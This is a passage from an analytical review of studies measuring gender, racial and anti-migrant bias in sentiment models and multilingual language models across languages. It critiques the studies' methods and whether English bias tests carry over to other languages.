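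A cleaner experiment would train a network with BERT's design on the reviews alone, starting from random values. Any difference between that network and ordinary BERT would come from pre-training. This would also address the paper's original question of which biases a system imports from a pre-trained model. A lower total bias score does not rule out imported bias, because pre-training could introduce a prejudice against Koreans while removing a larger number of accidental errors.

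The cause matters less to an engineer choosing between the two existing models. BERT was more accurate and less biased on average in every language. The distilled versions also had less bias than the baselines, and their F1 was at most 0.03 lower than full BERT's.

### Whether English is really the least biased

"Bias Beyond English" states in its introduction that models in other languages are more biased than English ones when the type of model, amount of data and kind of text are the same. In the results section, it claims only that English models "tend to be" less biased, which suggests exceptions.

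The race results are not directly comparable across languages, because the English pairs contrast two names, while the German and Japanese pairs usually contrast an identity term with an unmarked one. A word-count model may barely react to names, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own word-count system, trained on English tweets, provides some evidence of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range of its score differences was 0.09 to 0.2 wide on gender pairs, depending on the score it predicted, but less than 0.002 wide on race pairs. Averaging over twenty names on each side narrows that range, but so would names that rarely occur in the training tweets.

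The same could have happened with the English reviews. If neither Latisha nor Katie appeared in them, the baseline would rate both sentences identically and seem free of racial bias. In the German test, at least one sentence in each pair usually contains a common word such as *ihm*, for which the model has weights. English could therefore have the lower score even if its reviewers were no less prejudiced. The Spanish test also uses names, but to indicate migrant status rather than race.

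The gender comparison is fairer because every language uses familiar pairs such as "he" and "she". But the English models had the highest F1 score of each model type, so they may have been steadier because they were better at the task. Differences in the translated templates, the products reviewed and the text used to pre-train each BERT could also affect the ranking. The F1 scores don't show how well any model handled the test sentences, because they were measured on product reviews and none of the templates is about a product.

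Unlike Kiritchenko and Mohammad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between languages or models. The sentence pairs are not independent, since they share a few templates and words. A test that treated them as independent would probably have found many differences significant. With 2,000 pairs, it would give a bias score of 0.12 a 95% margin of error of about 0.014 if the score came from one-point drops, and about 0.03 if it came from four-point drops. A more suitable test would repeatedly leave out some templates and person words and check whether the ranking of languages stayed the same.

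The paper's claim that both gender and racial bias are present in all four new languages is also too strong, because Chinese had no test for racial bias.

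## Whether English results carry over to other languages

Studies of English gave good reason to expect biased sentiment models in other languages, and "Bias Beyond English" found some bias in every language it tested. The English results predicted less well how large the bias would be, which groups it would affect and which engineering choices would make it worse.

### The argument in steps

The case against testing only in English runs as follows:

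1. Organisations use sentiment analysis in many languages.
2. Models in every language tested show bias.
3. The size and pattern of that bias differ from English.
4. The groups that face prejudice differ between countries, so English group words cannot test for all of them.
5. Developers should therefore test a system in each language in which people will use it.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues state the first three claims in "Bias Beyond English". Their choice of local minority terms implies the claim about groups, but they don't argue for it. They don't state the conclusion either, and only invite other researchers to study more languages.

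If models had the same bias in every language, an English test would reveal it. The argument that English testing is inadequate therefore depends on bias differing between languages. The measured differences are open to doubt, because model accuracy and the kind of sentence pair also varied between languages.

The groups tested differ between languages, whatever bias the models show. The German test covers sixteen groups, including Turks, Kurds, Roma and Sorbs, a Slavic minority in eastern Germany. The Japanese test covers Chinese people, Koreans, Okinawans and foreigners in general. A developer in Japan can't learn whether a model is biased against Okinawans from its ratings of the African American and European American names in the English test.

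Translating English group words would not solve the problem, because a translation can have different connotations. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) gives the example of the Japanese word *gaijin*, which means roughly the same as "foreigner" but sounds more negative.

English results on gender bias had the best chance of carrying over, because every language in these studies has ordinary words for men and women.

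### Models that learn from English reviews

"Cross-lingual Transfer" is a follow-up to "Bias Beyond English" and uses the same test sentences. It examines a common shortcut. A developer who has no rated reviews in Japanese can take a model pre-trained on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews, and use it on Japanese text. The follow-up compares three versions of BERT for each language:

| Model | Pre-training text | Reviews for fine-tuning |
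|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The tested language | 200,000 in the tested language |
| Multilingual with local reviews | Many languages | 200,000 in the tested language |
| Multilingual with English reviews | Many languages | About 2.2 million in English |

The shortcut is to train a multilingual model on English reviews instead of local ones. To find out where any extra bias came from, "Bias Beyond English" also tests a multilingual model trained on local reviews. It attributes any increase in bias over the monolingual model to multilingual pre-training, and any further increase from switching to English reviews to the reviews themselves.

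Compared with the monolingual model, the shortcut had these effects:

| Language | Gender bias | Racial or anti-migrant bias |
|---|---|---|
| English | Rose | About the same |
| Japanese | Rose | About the same |
| Chinese | Rose | Not tested |
| German | About the same | Rose |
| Spanish | About the same | Rose |

The abstract says that cross-lingual systems "usually" become more biased, but bias clearly rose in at most five of the nine comparisons. The Chinese result is ambiguous because the paper elsewhere describes the average as similar in size but opposite in direction, with more jumps between extreme ratings. In her thesis, Goldfarb-Tarrant writes more cautiously that multilingual transfer "often" makes fairness problems worse.

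English results would have misled someone developing a German system about how moving to the multilingual model affects both kinds of bias. In English, the move raised gender bias and left racial bias unchanged. In German, it raised racial bias and left gender bias unchanged.

### Where the extra bias came from

In the follow-up, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute the changes in bias mostly to multilingual pre-training. It accounted for most of the change in gender bias in Japanese, German, Spanish and English, and for a large rise in racial bias in German. The English reviews mattered more for gender bias in Chinese and anti-migrant bias in Spanish.

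The models differ in more than their pre-training text. The multilingual model has 179 million adjustable numbers instead of 110 million, and a vocabulary about four times as large. The authors also trained it with a learning rate 100 times higher, so each training step could change the model much more. In early experiments, bias varied substantially with the random starting values, even when accuracy on reviews stayed stable. Combining five runs of each model reduced this variation, but it cannot remove the effect of the different learning rate.

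Another possible explanation is that the multilingual model trained on English reviews rated Japanese and German text poorly. If so, its ratings may have changed erratically with any unusual word. "Bias Beyond English" measured its accuracy only on English reviews, where its F1 score was 0.69, so its accuracy in Japanese and German is unknown.

The English results also suggest that prejudices from other languages are not the only cause of the bias. English gender bias rose when multilingual BERT replaced English BERT, although all the reviews were in English. The multilingual model may have absorbed prejudices from other languages, or it may handle each language less well because it has to cover so many. *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) calls the spread of stereotypes between languages "stereotype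 leakage". Leakage makes the first explanation plausible, but the follow-up's results are consistent with both.

None of this weakens the practical warning. A developer who takes the shortcut gets the whole package, whichever part of it causes the bias.

### Grammatical gender

Before running the experiment, the authors predicted that a shared multilingual model would raise gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese and lower it in German and Spanish. Spanish and German texts contain many gender markings, and earlier studies had found that models of such languages store more information about gender. The authors expected the shared model to spread this information across the languages.

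The direction of change matched the prediction in all five languages. If each direction were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 32 tries. But the decreases in German and Spanish were so slight that the authors elsewhere call the bias unchanged. And although the prediction was about pre-training, most of the change in Chinese came from the English reviews. Testing ten or twenty more languages would show whether the pattern is real.

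If grammar affects measured gender bias more than social attitudes do, gender bias results from English should carry over better to languages with similar grammar than to languages whose speakers have similar attitudes to women.

### The jump in German racial bias

In the follow-up, bias increased most in the multilingual model with German reviews, which often gave the lowest possible rating to sentences that mentioned a minority. The version with English reviews was less biased than the German one but more biased than the monolingual model, and many of its errors were drops from a very positive rating to a very negative one.

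The authors could not find out why racial bias rose in German. They suggest that some groups on the German list, such as Arabs, face prejudice in several Western languages, so text in one language could reinforce a bias in another. Prejudice against Okinawans is more local, which may be why racial bias did not rise in Japanese. The multilingual model may also split German words into less useful pieces. The authors released their models, so other researchers could check whether bias rose more against Arabs than against Sorbs, as the first explanation implies.

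The most consistent result in the follow-up is that average racial bias was never against the majority in any language or model. For this kind of bias, the direction found in English did carry over to the other languages. Part of the consistency in German and Japanese may come from the test design, which usually compares a minority term with a much more common word.

### Distilled models and the authors' advice

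Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual models but significantly increased their gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. In the monolingual models, it tended to reduce gender bias.

"Bias Beyond English" recommends that developers consider distilled models even when they have enough computing power for larger ones, because distilled models lost only about one F1 point out of 100 on average. Given the gender results, that advice is too broad for someone using cross-lingual transfer. The paper's other recommendations follow more directly from the evidence. Developers should test every new model and dataset, examine which ratings change as well as the average, and not assume that more data will reduce bias. The model trained with English reviews had over ten times as many reviews as the monolingual one and was often more biased.

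### The same model in five languages

The follow-up makes few comparisons between languages, because each monolingual BERT was trained on different text. The same caution applies to the ranking of languages in "Bias Beyond English".

*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023) has a better design for this question. It uses two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to rate the sentiment of text in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew. It first compares the models' accuracy on film subtitles with the same content in every language. Accuracy was similar in four languages and lower in Hebrew.

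Human translators then produced matching test sentences about race, religion and nationality. Every sentence named both a group and a gender, as in "This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate Hispanic men". The researchers measured how much the predicted probability of positive sentiment varied between groups, using the standard deviation. A score of zero would mean that the model treated all groups alike. The scores for sentences about women were:

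| Bias and model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Italian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, mBERT | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.126 |
| Race, XLM-R | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.159 |
| Religion, mBERT | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.205 |
| Religion, XLM-R | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Nationality, mBERT | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| Nationality, XLM-R | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.048 |

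Levy and colleagues correctly conclude that no language is consistently the least biased. But with the sentences about men included, English had the lowest or second-lowest bias score in ten of the twelve comparisons, counting ties. This is closer to the tendency in "Bias Beyond English" than their conclusion suggests. Hebrew had the highest score in eleven of the twelve. The models were also least accurate in Hebrew, which supports the suspicion that some of the measured bias reflects poor accuracy.

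Some preferences carried over between languages. Both models rated American and Canadian people more positively than average in every language, and Black people more negatively. Other preferences depended on the language of the text. Models favoured nationalities whose official language matched it, for example by rating Chinese sentences about Chinese people more positively than average. Ratings also depended on the term used. "African American" drew more positive ratings than average, although "Black" drew more negative ones. This is a problem for an English test that represents race only with African American names.

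### Why the two studies blame different stages of training

Levy and colleagues also tested whether multilingual training increases bias. Fine-tuning mBERT on all five languages instead of one increased the variation between groups in almost every case. Multilingual pre-training had no consistent effect. This seems to contradict the follow-up, which attributes bias mostly to pre-training.

The two studies changed different things. Levy and colleagues added other languages to the local fine-tuning data, while the follow-up replaced local reviews with English ones. To study pre-training, Levy and colleagues trained their own models on Wikipedia articles in either one language or five, and in one version kept the total amount of text the same for both. The follow-up used existing models that also differed in size, vocabulary and learning rate. Levy and colleagues therefore isolated the effect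 of pre-training better. Some of the effects that the follow-up attributes to multilingual text may come from those other differences.

Mixing different kinds of text probably caused part of the effect they found from multilingual fine-tuning. They used Amazon reviews for English, Spanish and Chinese, but had to use other sources for Hebrew and Italian. When they repeated the experiment with only the Amazon reviews, multilingual fine-tuning changed the predictions less. The follow-up avoided this problem by using Amazon reviews throughout.

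The studies also measured bias differently, one by the variation between five races and the other by the average gap between a majority and its minorities. The variation can increase without any change in the average gap. Neither study supports a general rule about which stage causes the bias, so a developer would have to test the finished system.

### A model that looked fair only in English

Câmara and colleagues trained models to rate the intensity of four emotions in tweets from 0 to 1. On English sentences with Black and white names, they estimated the effects of race, gender and the combination of the two for each emotion. None of the twelve effects was statistically significant for a word-count model, but eight were for BERT. "Bias Beyond English" instead found more bias in the word-count model than in BERT.

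Three differences could account for this. First, Câmara and colleagues left BERT unchanged and trained a small network on its output, partly because they wanted to measure bias in the public model. Fine-tuning might have taught BERT to ignore names. Second, their word-count model learned from a small set of tweets in which many of the names may never have occurred. Third, it predicted a continuous score, so a slight preference could not flip a rating from very positive to very negative.

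The word-count model showed no bias in English but did in other languages, so testing it only in English would have missed the problem. In Spanish, it rated sentences about women as significantly angrier than sentences about men. In Arabic, it gave sentences about women lower scores for all four emotions.

Grammar may be the reason, because Arabic and Spanish adjectives change with a person's gender and a word-count model treats the two forms as separate words. If so, the bias may be weak evidence of what people who tweet in Spanish think of women. The model would still score sentences about men and women differently, which is what matters to a company using the software.

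A bias found in English could also be reversed in another language. English BERT rated sentences with Arab names as more fearful than sentences with Anglo names, while Arabic BERT rated them as less fearful.

### Large language models

Research on newer models still concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers and found that the gap between English and other languages was widening. About half of the papers that studied only English did not name the language. The survey also warns that averaging results across many languages can hide the one in which a model performs worst.

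Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) worked with native and fluent speakers to build *SHADES*, a test set of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages that records where people recognise each one. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared across regions, which supports the view that gender tests carry over to other languages better than tests of race do.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the probability that a model assigns to a stereotype with the probability it assigns to a similar sentence about another group. A positive score means that the model favours the stereotype. For gender stereotypes in Chinese, average scores ranged from −0.11 for a Llama 3 model on stereotypes about men to 0.43 for the largest Qwen2 model on stereotypes about women. Across the whole set, bias depended on the combination of model, language and type of stereotype. When the researchers asked chat models about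 stereotypes in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, the models consistently failed to give meaningful answers, which does not show that they are unbiased.

Llama 3 and Qwen2 date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores can't be used to judge current systems. The general finding has held up better. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews SHADES and other multilingual studies and finds that stereotyping varies by language with no single pattern.

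Newer studies also have to choose between comparable sentences and natural ones. For comparability, *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reuses SHADES in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. It keeps only stereotypes that name the group first and in which the group can be changed without changing other words. Of the 304 stereotypes, 194 remained in English but only 158 in Chinese. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) instead draws 12,000 items from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. These posts mention local concerns that a translation would miss, but their content differs between languages, so the paper warns against treating its comparisons as effects of language alone.

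A test in many languages can still depend on the judgement of English speakers. *StereoTales* (2026) covers stories in ten languages from 23 models, but all 247 people who rated the resulting associations were in the United Kingdom. Language models used as judges can also be stricter in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which covers 23 languages, model judges were most lenient towards languages with less training data, such as Hindi, while English was among the languages they judged most strictly. When GPT-4.1-mini judged answers to safety questions using one pass mark for all languages, the share it accepted differed by about 20 percentage points between languages. If a judge like this scored a bias test, a model could seem fairer in Hindi than in English without behaving any better.
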